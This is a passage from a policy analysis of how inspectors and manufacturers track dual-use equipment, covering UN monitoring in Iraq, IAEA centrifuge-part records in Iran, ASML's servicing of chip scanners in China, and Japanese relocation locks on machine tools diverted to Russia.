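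While the inspectors were away, Iraq developed two missiles. The Al Samoud-2 had a body 760 millimeters wide and an SA-2 engine, which broke both of UNSCOM's additional limits, and it could fly farther than 150 kilometers. For the Al Fatah, Iraq repaired two casting chambers, which are used to fill rocket motors with solid fuel. Iraq had partly destroyed these chambers under UN supervision in 1991.

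UNMOVIC's inspectors arrived on November 27, 2002, under the threat of an American-led invasion. By early 2003 they had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, according to a UN account published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. At every site that inspectors had visited before 1998, they recorded again what each building was for and what it contained, and checked the tagged equipment. With just over 200 staff in the country, they reached 411 sites, nearly four a day, before they withdrew in March 2003. In February UNMOVIC ruled that the Al Samoud-2 missile was illegal, and Iraq had destroyed 72 of the 97 it had declared by the time the inspectors left.

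A few hundred people could rebuild the baseline, at least roughly, in under four months, though Iraq had given them prompt access at almost every site while an invasion force assembled nearby.

### What left the sites after 2003

UNMOVIC's inspectors did not return to Iraq after the invasion, so its analysts in New York studied satellite images. By May 2005 they had examined 378 of the 411 sites. UNMOVIC's *Twenty-first quarterly report* (2005) found that 109 of those sites had been stripped to some degree, up from about 90 of 353 in its *Twentieth quarterly report* (2005) three months earlier. Monitored equipment and materials were gone entirely from 52 sites and partly from 44. At the other 13, items stored in the open had disappeared.

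The inspectors' lists showed that the 109 sites had held about 7,900 monitored items. The losses varied greatly by type of equipment:

| Equipment | Recorded in Iraq | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for making missile parts, such as furnaces and flow-forming machines | 340 | 289 | 85% |
| Solid-fuel production equipment for missiles | 132 | 94 | 71% |
| Chemical reactor vessels | 98 | 53 | 54% |
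| Missile test equipment | 169 | 85 | 50% |
| Fermenters, bioreactors and jacketed tanks | 405 | 37 | 9% |

These figures come from comparing old inventories with satellite images. The analysts could see that a building was gone or gutted, but not who had taken the machines or where. They also drew no conclusions about equipment inside undamaged buildings. Looters probably sold much of the missing equipment as scrap, and fire may have destroyed some. UNMOVIC's *Nineteenth quarterly report* (2004) described the fate of about 800 pieces of chemical equipment at Al Qaa Qaa, a huge explosives complex, as "uncertain".

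Heavy industrial machines disappeared at much higher rates than laboratory equipment, so their size did not protect them. UNMOVIC suggested that the biological sites lost less because they were smaller and probably better guarded. Almost all of the missile equipment had been in working order.

Twenty-three SA-2 engines turned up in scrap yards in Jordan and another 22 in a scrap yard in Rotterdam. When the inspectors withdrew, 326 engines from the Al Samoud-2 program had been awaiting destruction in Iraq. If all 45 came from that group, 281 were still unaccounted for. UNMOVIC asked all of Iraq's neighbors whether monitored goods had crossed their territory. Syria and Iran replied that no such scrap had, and Saudi Arabia had not answered by May 2005.

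An UNMOVIC spokesman told RFE/RL (2004) that the commission had tagged thousands of pieces of equipment. He said the continuing destruction of sites was eroding the commission's "snapshot" of Iraq from March 2003.

The Muthanna chemical weapons plant shows how a single visit can narrow down when a loss happened. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, reported that somebody had breached all the sealed structures there and removed equipment. Because of the looting, it could not tell whether Iraq's government had taken the equipment after 1998 or others had taken it after March 2003. But UNMOVIC had inspected the bunker area in December 2002 and found the seals intact and Iraqi guards on duty, so whoever broke those seals did it after that visit.

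UNMOVIC never made another count on the ground. In its final briefing, its acting chairman said that insurgents had reportedly used chlorine, a chemical the UN had once monitored, in attacks (UN Security Council, 2007).

### Centrifuge parts in Iran

Iran's July 2015 agreement with six world powers limited how many centrifuges it could run to enrich uranium. Counting the machines in its declared plants was not enough, because Iran builds its own centrifuges and a workshop could have made extra ones for a secret plant. The negotiators therefore had the IAEA track two parts that are difficult to make, the rotor tube (the thin-walled cylinder that spins the uranium gas) and the bellows (a flexible joint between sections of tube).

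Under the agreement's nuclear annex, Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows and report every change for 20 years. Inspectors could count and number the parts. Iran also had to declare the flow-forming and filament-winding machines that made them, and the IAEA could monitor these machines continuously with seals and cameras. The agency could then compare the number of parts the workshops had made with the number of centrifuges in plants and storage.

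The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped much of the extra monitoring. Under a temporary arrangement the IAEA's cameras continued to record, but Iran kept the recordings. According to Crisis Group, which tracks the dispute, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told its Board that September that Iran was not answering requests for access to the equipment. He said his confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had declined significantly. In November he said that repeatedly extending the arrangement was making the record harder to restore. Crisis Group reported that Iran was also refusing access to a centrifuge workshop at Karaj.

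In June 2022 Iran decided to remove all the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the agreement. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that it had therefore lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, "which it will not be possible to restore".

Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran had installed about 22,000 centrifuges before the strikes of June 2025, about 14,700 of them advanced, according to Iran International. Neither figure includes centrifuges Iran might have made after 2021 and kept elsewhere.

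Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The strikes also hit two centrifuge manufacturing sites, Karaj and Kalaye Electric, and Karaj was attacked again in 2026. In June 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) criticized the IAEA for not reporting what it had observed about the condition of either site. According to the IAEA, its Board had asked in November 2025 for information on Iran's centrifuge inventories as well as its uranium. In September 2026 Grossi said he could not report on what the Board had requested, according to The Jerusalem Post.

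The most pressing gap now is at an enrichment plant in Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect. The agency said in a confidential report on November 13, 2026, that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If the record of rotor tubes had survived, the agency could at least have estimated how many centrifuges Iran had available to put there.

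Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

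Najafi's argument is reasonable for the uranium at the bombed sites, since inspectors had access to it until the attacks. It does not explain the loss of the centrifuge record, which Iran caused three years before the first strike, though after the United States had abandoned the agreement.

### Repairing a broken record

A tag shows that a machine is in place only when somebody reads it, and a camera is useful only if inspectors receive its recordings. UNSCOM (1994) warned the Security Council that it could not give the assurances the Council wanted if Iraq systematically blocked access to sites. Putting the tags and cameras back later does not fill the gap in the record, so inspectors have to recount the machines and compare the result with a total they trust.

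It's much easier to find out how many machines a country should have if they were imported than if they were made at home. Suppose an Iranian workshop could make ten rotor tubes a day. After a month without cameras, inspectors would have to allow for up to 300 unrecorded tubes, and after three years for nearly 11,000. If Iran then opened every building it admitted to having, inspectors could count the centrifuges inside but would not know how many there should be.

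The UN inspectors had a better starting point for Iraq's Scud missiles because the foreign supplier had their serial numbers. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of the missiles in 1991. Inspectors dug up the remains, compared the serial numbers with the supplier's, and by 1997 had accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles. The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that only two were missing.

Imported scanners are more like the Scuds, because ASML and Nikon know how many they have shipped. Even after years without checks, a full count in China could reveal how many of those machines were missing, and inspectors could identify the missing ones by serial number. The count would not cover scanners that Chinese companies built themselves or assembled from salvaged parts. It would also require access to every fab that might have an imported scanner, and the UN obtained comparable access in Iraq only under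 the threat of war. UNMOVIC thought its authority to go anywhere at any time was unlikely to be a model for future inspections.

The monitoring still seems to have constrained both countries while it lasted. In 1992 and 1993 Iraq hid two banned missile projects from the inspectors but halted them once monitoring was fully working. UNMOVIC found that Iraq resumed banned missile work only while the inspectors were away. For about five years, the agency could follow Iran's production of centrifuge parts.

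It is less clear how much of this restraint came from the monitoring. Iraq was also under sanctions, and the Iraq Survey Group found no sign that it had revived its chemical or biological programs even while inspectors were absent. Iran had agreed to limits in return for sanctions relief, and it began to exceed them in 2019, while the cameras were still running. The evidence on Iraq's missiles is stronger, because Iraq's behavior changed when the inspectors left, although sanctions stayed in place. But this evidence comes mainly from the inspectors' assessment of their own work.

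Both systems also gave a clear warning when they ended. Other governments knew that Iran had removed the cameras, though they could not see what it did next. These governments had little leverage over the workshops because Iran could make centrifuges without foreign help, whereas a fab depends on foreign manufacturers to service its scanners.

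## What do manufacturers know about machines they have sold?

A fab that buys a scanner also buys years of service from its manufacturer, whose engineers install and calibrate the machine and return to replace worn parts, update the software and trace faults. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML earned €3.289 billion from its business with installed machines, about 28 percent of its revenue, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article by the Chinese chip-industry news outlet 芯智讯.

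### What servicing shows the maker

The broad definition of servicing in the MATCH Act, the US bill on immersion scanners, lists the contacts a maker can have with a machine it has sold. These include installation, calibration, repair, refurbishment, testing, fault diagnosis, software updates, training and help with the fab's process, whether engineers work on site or remotely. The maker can learn something about the machine from most of these contacts, unless the owner interferes.

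| Contact | What the maker can learn | How the owner can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | The address, serial numbers and original configuration | Move or sell the machine later |
| Maintenance and repair | Whether the machine is still there, and what anyone has added or removed | Do the work in-house or hire someone else |
| Orders for spare parts | That somebody is running a machine of that model | Forward the parts to another fab |
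| Software updates | Which machine the owner wants to upgrade, and how | Keep running the old version |
| Fault logs and remote diagnostics | How hard the machine has worked and which parts are wearing out | Disconnect the machine or withhold the files |

ASML's engineers probably see far more Chinese scanners than government inspectors do. 芯智讯 cites an estimate that Chinese fabs had imported about 343 of ASML's immersion scanners by early 2026, close to the 350 that @lithos_graphein gives. If each one needed maintenance every six months, as the American Enterprise Institute reports, and ASML did all of it, its engineers would service these scanners nearly 700 times a year. The number is probably lower, since some of the 343 may no longer run and fabs do part of the work themselves. By comparison, BIS approved 174 verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, for goods of every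 kind.

An engineer who opens a scanner is also well placed to notice a swapped module or a copied serial plate. But the engineer's employer wants the customer's next order, and the engineer sees only the machines that the customer asks the company to service.

How much a manufacturer knows about a machine also depends on the service contract. According to a 2024 Bloomberg article republished by TechCentral, ASML offers some customers joint service contracts, which let them do some routine maintenance themselves and access the machine's system. ASML says it cannot see its customers' proprietary data, but @lithos_graphein writes that scanners generate machine data that even the fabs running them cannot see. ASML may therefore know how well a scanner is working without knowing which chips it is printing.

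Makers can lose track of a machine once its first owner sells it. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, said he had found machines whose original manufacturers "had no idea where they were after multiple points of sale", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Regulators Could Mandate Location Tracking for Certain Chip Exports, Expert Says*. Buyers can use such resales to hide the real user. Some old machines return to their maker for overhaul. ASML's largest refurbishment center, in Taoyuan, Taiwan, handles the company's oldest surviving product line, according to EDB's *Asia to remain center of chip industry despite West's push*.

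### ASML's count of its EUV scanners

ASML makes its strongest claims about its EUV scanners. After the US commerce secretary suggested in June 2026 that one might be in China, Bloomberg described an internal ASML presentation that counted 314 EUV scanners in operation worldwide and 26 retired, with none in China. According to the presentation, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, the scanners communicate continuously with ASML, which can detect interruptions and unusual activity, and a customer cannot dismantle, move and reinstall one without ASML's help.

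In early December ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, repeated that the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running, according to 驱动之家's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026).

No outside body has published a check of this count. American officials told Bloomberg that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV scanners, including systems for transporting them, but would not show their evidence. ASML denies shipping China any component specially designed for an EUV machine.

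The company's claim about complete machines is plausible, because there are few of them and they need its constant attention. A lost connection would alert ASML that something had happened to a scanner, but wouldn't show where it had gone. A retired scanner sends no signal, so ASML has to rely on its records of what became of those 26 machines and their parts.

The EUV count covers 340 machines, almost the same number as the immersion scanners that Chinese fabs have imported, so a list of the Chinese fleet would be about as long as one ASML already keeps. But Fouquet has claimed less about these older machines. At an event in November 2026, he said that ASML learns a delivered machine's true condition by maintaining it, according to 王 (2026), *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, on the Chinese news site Guancha.

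### Can ASML switch a scanner off?

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing "people familiar with the matter", that ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could disable their most sophisticated machines if China invaded Taiwan (*ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan*, Bloomberg Law, 2024). Two of these people said that when the Dutch government met ASML, the company reassured officials that it could do this remotely. According to the sources, ASML can force its EUV machines to shut down as part of regular servicing and updates.

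ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. ASML told The Register, a British technology news site, only that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN the previous September that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable", but his remark does not show that anyone can switch off a scanner remotely.

Later accounts made the story sound more certain than it was. The heise article *In case China invades Taiwan* attributed the shutdown claim to ASML itself and said the company had assured the US government, although Bloomberg's sources had described a meeting with the Dutch.

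Bloomberg's report that EUV scanners can be stopped remotely may well be right, since a maker that updates a machine's software remotely could plausibly stop it too. This ability would still do little against diversion in China, because it reportedly covers EUV scanners and ASML says China has none. A remote command also works only on a connected machine, so someone planning to divert a scanner could disconnect it first. Relocation locks are meant to avoid this weakness by keeping a moved machine off until its maker unlocks it.

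### How long does a scanner run without its maker?

The American Enterprise Institute took its six-month figure from a December 2025 commentary by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. The figure is how often a DUV scanner needs specialized maintenance. A scanner might keep running for longer than that without maintenance.

EUV scanners seem to depend on ASML the most. Bloomberg's sources said they need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without the company's spare parts. McGuire doubts that China could keep immersion scanners running without ASML, but Fouquet said in November 2026 that they would not necessarily stop. He promised that another company would begin servicing them under its own brand as soon as ASML left. He said this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, and that their customers' fabs were still running.

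Both men have reasons to slant their answers. McGuire wants a servicing ban, which is easier to justify if it would hurt. Fouquet wants to keep a market that provided 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水：就算撤走DUV工程师，中国晶圆厂照样转* (2026), so he benefits if people think a ban would not work.

The best available test of whether fabs need equipment makers' support came in late 2022, when American makers stopped supporting their machines at advanced Chinese fabs. Three years later, by McGuire's own account, SMIC's most advanced fab still had China's largest 7-nanometer production line, and its capacity and yields had grown. This suggests that a fab can keep etch, deposition and similar machines working for years after their makers leave, or can replace the machines.

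It is weaker evidence about scanners, because ASML continued to maintain them throughout. McGuire says these fabs did well because allied tools and maintenance were still being supplied. SMIC also obtained American instruments and cleaning supplies through the channels that BIS later penalized.

芯智讯 reports that Chinese fabs do much of the daily upkeep themselves but still rely heavily on ASML to calibrate the core modules, diagnose difficult faults and repair or replace parts. The light source, lenses and wafer stage all have parts that wear out on a known schedule. After a ban, fabs could keep some of the scanners running with their own engineers, stocks of spares and outside contractors, but repairs and software problems would become harder to handle. Nikon, Canon and Chinese toolmakers have some ability to repair such machines, and there is an active trade in used and refurbished parts.

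Nobody has published how many months a neglected immersion scanner lasts, and a single number would probably be misleading. Drift of a few nanometers matters most to a fab that prints a layer in several exposures that must line up, so 7-nanometer production would suffer before 28-nanometer production. A fab with thirty scanners could also strip two for parts to keep the rest running, but the owner of a single diverted scanner would need the maker's help or a steady supply of parts much sooner.

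### The case for a servicing ban, and against it

The MATCH Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2026, and Congress is deciding whether to attach it to the annual defense bill, with votes expected around mid-December. The act would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls. After that, Washington could apply its own rules to allied companies' equipment and servicing.

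McGuire argues that without a ban, China may be able to keep its existing 7-nanometer production for the foreseeable future, whereas a ban would probably cause it to degrade. Allied staff work on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities, and he says they help these fabs upgrade production as well as maintain it. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) raises the concern that allied and American servicing is helping to improve China's own lithography machines, which are not yet ready for production.

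Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute would apply the servicing ban according to what a scanner can do, regardless of who owns it, so that an unlisted fab could not keep a capable machine running. If the Dutch refused to cooperate, Fedasiuk and Torres would have Washington restrict the American components and software used in servicing. This would be a serious threat because ASML buys light sources from Cymer, a California company it owns.

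Fouquet's main objection is that a ban would push Chinese fabs to learn to maintain the machines themselves, and they would keep that skill if the policy changed. ASML would also lose what he calls control over the machines. @lithos_graphein, who also opposes a ban, expects worse, because Chinese engineers would be free to take apart ASML's scanners and study the machine data, which @lithos_graphein believes would show them how ASML improves its designs. Chinese fabs own the scanners and already have physical access to them, but their main reason for leaving them intact is that they want ASML to keep servicing them. A ban would remove that reason.

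How much servicing helps verification depends on which fabs the engineers stop visiting. If ASML stopped serving advanced fabs but continued to serve all the others, it would notice a scanner moved from an older fab to an advanced one when the next maintenance came due, even with no staff at the advanced fab. A ban on servicing any immersion scanner in China would remove this check. So would a gradual shift to local contractors, because ASML couldn't tell a fab that had secretly sold its scanner from one that had switched to a cheaper repair service.

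Dutch and Japanese engineers stayed in the advanced fabs after American companies left, so they could still see upgrades and changes of use there. It is not publicly clear how much of what they see reaches any government, so it is hard to say how much information governments would lose if a ban made these engineers leave too. If their observations stay inside the company, a government would lose only the chance to ask for them.

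The financial stakes help explain why the Dutch government opposes the bill. Bank of America estimated that a complete ban on selling and servicing immersion scanners in China would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to 芯智讯.

### What makers have to report

American export law does more to restrict what companies do with suspicious information than to make them report it. An exporter that sees a red flag in an order has to resolve it, apply for a license or drop the sale. If it drops the sale, it generally does not have to tell BIS who tried to buy. A company that discovers its own violation usually does not have to report it either, but may do so in return for a lighter penalty, as Exyte did. License conditions and license exceptions such as RFF can add stricter duties.

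General Prohibition 10, a provision of the US export regulations, bars anyone from servicing an item they know to be involved in a violation. This discourages manufacturers from checking whether their machines were diverted. An engineer who confirms a diversion has to stop working on the machine, and the company loses both the service income and its ability to observe the machine. BIS treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but it would have to prove the avoidance. McGuire wants BIS to declare that listed advanced fabs have probably acquired equipment illegally or will use it to make chips illegally, so that any company would need a license to service machines there.

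European rules also focus on the sale. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation requires exporters to notify their government if they know that an unlisted item they are about to export is meant for certain weapons or military uses. That duty does not cover a scanner that a customer moves to another fab three years after delivery. License conditions can't cover such moves for many of the scanners already in China either, because about 270 of the 343 in the Chinese estimate are NXT:1980i machines, a model that needed no Dutch license until September 2024.

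Miller said that makers often face no direct legal liability for a machine that has been resold several times, and so have little incentive to track it. Exporters in the United States and Europe generally have to keep their sales records for only five years, although a scanner can run for much longer.

Miller expected governments to require something like GPS tracking on complex chipmaking machines, and thought companies would accept it because they already want to know who buys their machines secondhand. A rule requiring makers to report when they service a machine would need no new hardware. Whenever a maker sent an engineer or a major part to a Chinese fab, it would give its government the machine's serial number and address. The rule could cover scanners that shipped without a license, for as long as their owners wanted the maker's help.

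## Do machines that lock when moved prevent diversion?

Since 2006, some Japanese makers of metal-cutting machine tools have built in a safeguard called relocation detection. It senses when a machine has been moved and keeps it from running until the maker unlocks it. A new owner therefore has to contact the maker to use the machine, even if the maker lost track of it after a few resales. Most machine tools are lathes, which turn a piece of metal against a blade, or milling machines, which move a spinning blade across it. The best are computer-controlled and accurate to within a few thousandths of a millimeter, so a machine that makes car parts can also make parts for missiles or uranium centrifuges.

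### How the lock works

*Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), a notice to users from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA), shows the warning plate on machines that lock when moved. According to the plate, the machine stops working if somebody relocates it or if it vibrates beyond a set limit, and the owner should call the service office before moving it. Machines from Yamazaki Mazak, a large Japanese maker, won't run after being moved until the company supplies a unique pass code, according to American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*.

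Every machine from the German-Japanese company DMG MORI has a GPS-based device and needs unlocking before its first use, according to the company's *Export Control*. Employees responsible for export control register the coordinates of the approved site and the name of the colleague who will go there. That colleague travels to the site and confirms that a second GPS reading matches the registered coordinates. The machine stays off if somebody moves it without permission.

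Much of this procedure's strength comes from not letting the person at the machine decide where it may run. But matching coordinates show only that the machine is at the right address, so DMG MORI relies on document checks and visits before the sale to find out who the customer is.

Unlike a remote shutdown, the lock still works if the owner disconnects the machine, but it does not show where the machine has gone. Neither maker describes an alarm that reports the new location, so a locked lathe could sit abroad for years before anyone asked for the code to unlock it.

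### What buyers promise on paper

Japan also asks buyers for written promises. Its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which licenses exports, relies on three kinds of document, and they restrict the buyer to different degrees:

| Document | Moving or reselling inside the country | Exporting |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of assurance | No restriction | Needs the supplier's prior agreement |
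| Letter of assurance | Needs the supplier's prior written consent | Needs the supplier's prior written consent |
| End-use certificate | Owner may resell if the new buyer signs its own certificate | Owner must consult the Japanese exporter first |

The user's promises last until the machine is worn out or scrapped, according to JMTBA (2024). If the user breaks a promise, METI may ask the Japanese exporter to stop doing business with the local dealer involved, which gives dealers a reason to watch their customers.

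The association also tells owners to call the supplier before they merge, go bankrupt, scrap the machine or evacuate, or if their government asks them to move the machine. A merger would not trigger the lock, because the machine stays where it is, so the supplier depends on the owner to call. A bankrupt company has little reason to do so. When an end-use certificate passes to a new buyer, both companies keep a copy, but one careless owner can leave a gap in the chain of signatures.

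### Why the makers adopted it

Two criminal cases drew attention to Japan's precision industry in the years when the locks appeared. In June 2007 a Japanese court sentenced four former executives of Mitutoyo, which makes precision measuring devices, and fined the company ¥45 million (about $350,000) for illegally sending five devices to its Malaysian subsidiary through Singapore. According to NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, the investigation followed IAEA inspections in late 2003 and early 2004 that found one of the company's products. Toki and Lieggi (2008) describe a later case against Horkos, a machine tool company that authorities suspected of illegally exporting machines between 2004 and 2006 and understating their specifications to avoid the license requirement.

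A lock would have done little in either case, because the exporter was the suspect and a dishonest maker can unlock its own machines. The makers were more worried about resale, which they could not control. In a March 2007 notice, METI complained of a run of suspected export violations and praised machine tool companies that were starting to detect relocation. By that December, Mazak was fitting detectors to every new machine, and the president of its American company accepted that some customers might be reluctant to buy the machines, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007).

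After praising the device, METI began rewarding its use in a notice of November 2009, which it replaced with broader terms in October 2010. Under the 2010 notice, a buyer whose machine has the device can move the machine within the country without prior consent, as long as the owner and user stay the same. The maker must guarantee that the machine will lock if it leaves the floor where it was installed, even for another floor of the same building. The maker keeps the code and must get the exporter's consent before releasing it. The exporter must check that the buyer is still keeping its other promises.

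The buyer still needs approval, but only to restart the machine, and it cannot skip that step. If the same rule applied to scanners, a chipmaker could move one between its own plants without filing anything in advance, but the scanner would stay off until someone had looked into the move.

Makers sometimes ship controlled machines to a foreign dealer's stock before anyone knows who will buy them. Since March 2014, METI has allowed such sales to a group of destinations only if the machines have the device. The rule opened stock sales to China and India but tightened the requirements for countries such as Thailand and Vietnam, where METI had previously allowed these sales without the device. METI's reason was that buyers of stock machines kept breaking their promises.

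The industry objected in a February 2015 letter to METI. Companies had said in a survey that the locking device made small lathes too expensive to compete. Because the rules limited who could enter the unlocking code, a maker without a local service network had to send someone from Japan. The letter asked METI to exempt seven Asian destinations and to punish the dealers responsible for diversion. METI's position seems stronger on this point, since a dealer's record helps little when nobody knows the final buyer.

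METI has since added another incentive. Its reform, which took effect on May 28, 2025, made machines with the device that are going to some destinations eligible for a bulk license, which covers many shipments at once.

### Tsugami lathes in Russia

In August 2025 Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, described an investigation by Japan's trade ministry, METI, into Japanese machines in Russian arms factories. According to *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, 2025), the ministry found that more than 300 precision machines made by Tsugami, a Japanese lathe company, had gone missing after being sold to seven Chinese companies. Investigators had traced about 30 of them to Russia. Japan ordered Tsugami to end its contracts with the intermediaries and stop supporting its machines in Russia, because it had no way to disable them remotely.

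Customs data show that shipments of Tsugami machines and parts to Russia rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024, according to *Yen don't stink*, an investigation by the Russian exile news outlet The Insider. If the 30 traced machines had made up all of the 2024 trade, each would have cost about $2 million, far more than such a lathe normally sells for, so investigators had probably found only a small part of what had arrived.

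*“Lost” Machines* (2025), by the Ukrainian research group StateWatch, names the main companies on the route. Ele Technology, a Chinese company registered in April 2022, shipped $49 million worth in less than ten months of 2024 before the United States sanctioned it. A Moscow distributor, AMG, bought 88 percent of that year's imports. *War Machine* (2024), by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that analyzes trade records, adds that an Emirati broker directed Ele's shipments to AMG. C4ADS could learn little about how the machines had reached such middlemen.

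These accounts do not show whether the missing lathes had relocation locks. The lack of a remote switch does not rule locks out, because they work without one. Russian factories were evidently using Tsugami machines, so either the machines had no locks, or somebody had bypassed them or supplied the codes.

Many of these machines probably never had a locking device. Tsugami also builds machines in China, and METI's rules on the device apply to controlled goods that exporters ship from Japan. When StateWatch's journalists posed as Russian buyers, a Chinese dealer told them it could not deliver Japanese-built machines but could send any model from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary. The dealer asked for no information about the buyer. METI told The Insider that it knew Tsugami manufactured in China and that it gave the company information to help it keep export controls strict.

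The machine's age explains a few other cases. According to Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production*, Ele advertised a Tsugami lathe from 2001, before any maker is known to have fitted locks. Ele did not exist until 2022, so the lathe was still worth selling after more than 20 years. If makers fitted locks only to new machines, it would take about that long for all machines in use to have them.

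Only four of the 206 shipments in 2024 were labeled "used", so most of the machines had probably never run in a declared user's factory. A lock that starts working only after installation would not have stopped their diversion. To do that, a lock would have to be active when the machine leaves the manufacturer, as DMG MORI's appears to be.

### DMG MORI's machines in Russia

DMG MORI, which had a factory in Ulyanovsk, Russia, announced in March 2022 that it was ending all business in the country. Journalists later reported that its machines were still on sale there. Grothe (2024), in *Machines from German company apparently still traded in Russia*, described a conformity declaration that a Russian equipment supplier issued in January 2024 for machines from the Ulyanovsk plant. The declaration does not prove that anyone sold any of them.

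In reply, DMG MORI (2024) wrote that former employees had sold 122 Russian-built machines without authorized management's knowledge. The company said it had broken no export rules and could not have supervised the people involved. It also said the Russian government had expropriated the plant in February 2024, so the company could no longer investigate what happened there.

In another reply that August, DMG MORI (2024) described the buyers as three companies "from the civil sector". Grothe quotes an earlier press release in which the company said these three had bought almost all of the machines and resold them to Russian customers. The initial buyers' line of business is therefore weak evidence about who uses the machines now.

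The 122 machines probably had no locks, although DMG MORI did not address this in either reply. The company started fitting them in 2006 to machines built in Japan, and all its factories have done so only since 2023, by which time the Ulyanovsk plant had stopped work. A lock might also have failed to prevent the diversion because the sellers came from the company's staff, but under the current procedure they would have needed approval from export control employees elsewhere.

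The expropriation is harder to guard against. The Russian state took over a whole factory without moving any of its equipment, and a relocation lock would not detect such a takeover.

### How good is the lock?

The available evidence contains no confirmed case of a locked machine running after an unauthorized move. This is limited support for locks, because makers have little reason to publicize failures and investigators seldom report whether a machine had a lock. A better test would check how many of the machines found in Russia had locks. Ukraine's military intelligence service keeps a public database, which listed 1,635 foreign machine tools in 218 Russian plants on April 29, 2026, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ukrainian Govt exposes foreign technology fuelling Russia's war*. If makers disclosed which of these left the factory with a lock, researchers could compare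 the share of locked machines in the database with the share among all machines sold.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the lock works. In October 2021, the machine tool association and a Japanese export control body jointly asked METI not to treat an unauthorized move as a breach if the device had already locked the machine. The exporter would prove this with three photographs showing the whole machine, its locked screen and its serial number. Companies would be unlikely to ask for this if machines never locked in practice. The two bodies also acknowledged that machine tools accounted for nearly all broken assurances, so the locks had not stopped owners from moving machines without permission.

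The two bodies argued that a locked machine poses no security risk because it cannot cut metal. It cannot cut metal while it stays locked, but once it is in an unknown building, its owner can strip it for parts and has time to look for a way around the lock. The owner might get a code from an insider, give the maker a false reason for the move, or replace the electronics that enforce the lock.

The lock also depends on the maker being willing to lose sales. DMG MORI refuses to deliver to customers who reject the device, and says this led to about ¥8 billion in canceled orders in fiscal year 2023. Some of those customers presumably bought from a competitor that did not insist. Tsugami had more to lose in China. According to Financial Times figures that StateWatch cites, China provided over 60 percent of Tsugami's sales in 2023, and more than 100,000 of its lathes operate there. The 300 missing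 machines are about 0.3 percent of that number, and a company that sells through dealers could easily overlook them.

### Locking a scanner

A general mechanic can unload, level and wire up many lathes, and the new owner can start cutting within days. An immersion scanner needs a prepared cleanroom and specialists who can realign its optics and stages. ASML says that customers cannot reinstall an EUV scanner without its help, so the need for its engineers already restricts relocation as a lock would. A lock would add more protection for immersion scanners, because ASML has made no such claim about them and local contractors are learning to maintain them.

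The objections that Japanese makers raised also matter less for scanners. A device that makes a small lathe uncompetitive would hardly affect the price of a machine that costs $55 million or more. China has about 350 immersion scanners, so ASML could send an engineer to every one that moved. And since ASML and Nikon are the only established makers, the Dutch and Japanese governments could require the lock on both companies' scanners, leaving customers no foreign supplier that sells scanners without it.

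False alarms would cost more, however. A scanner that prints 275 wafers an hour loses 6,600 wafer exposures for each day it waits for an engineer, so if an earthquake could trigger the lock, there would need to be a quick way to reset it. The lock would also need to allow small moves inside the cleanroom. METI's standard does this by counting only moves off the original floor.

Governments would have to decide who may approve unlocking a machine. An unlock code could well count as one of the software keys that already need BIS authorization. The Netherlands could write a similar condition into its licenses, so that ASML could not restart a relocated scanner without government approval. A ban on servicing might prevent ASML from unlocking even a scanner that its owner had moved lawfully.

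The scanners already in China are the main difficulty. ASML could offer to fit locks during maintenance or as a condition of an upgrade, but the owners would have to agree, and those planning a diversion would refuse. For now, owners need ASML's help to reinstall a scanner after moving it, which gives some protection. That protection will disappear if Chinese engineers learn to reinstall scanners without ASML, and those engineers would also be the most likely to find a way around a lock.

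## How could a chipmaking machine prove its own location and condition?

A relocation lock keeps a moved machine from running, but the maker learns where the machine went only if the new owner calls. A scanner could instead send regular reports about itself that its owner cannot forge. Engineers call this remote attestation. The device signs a statement of its identity and software, and someone elsewhere checks it.

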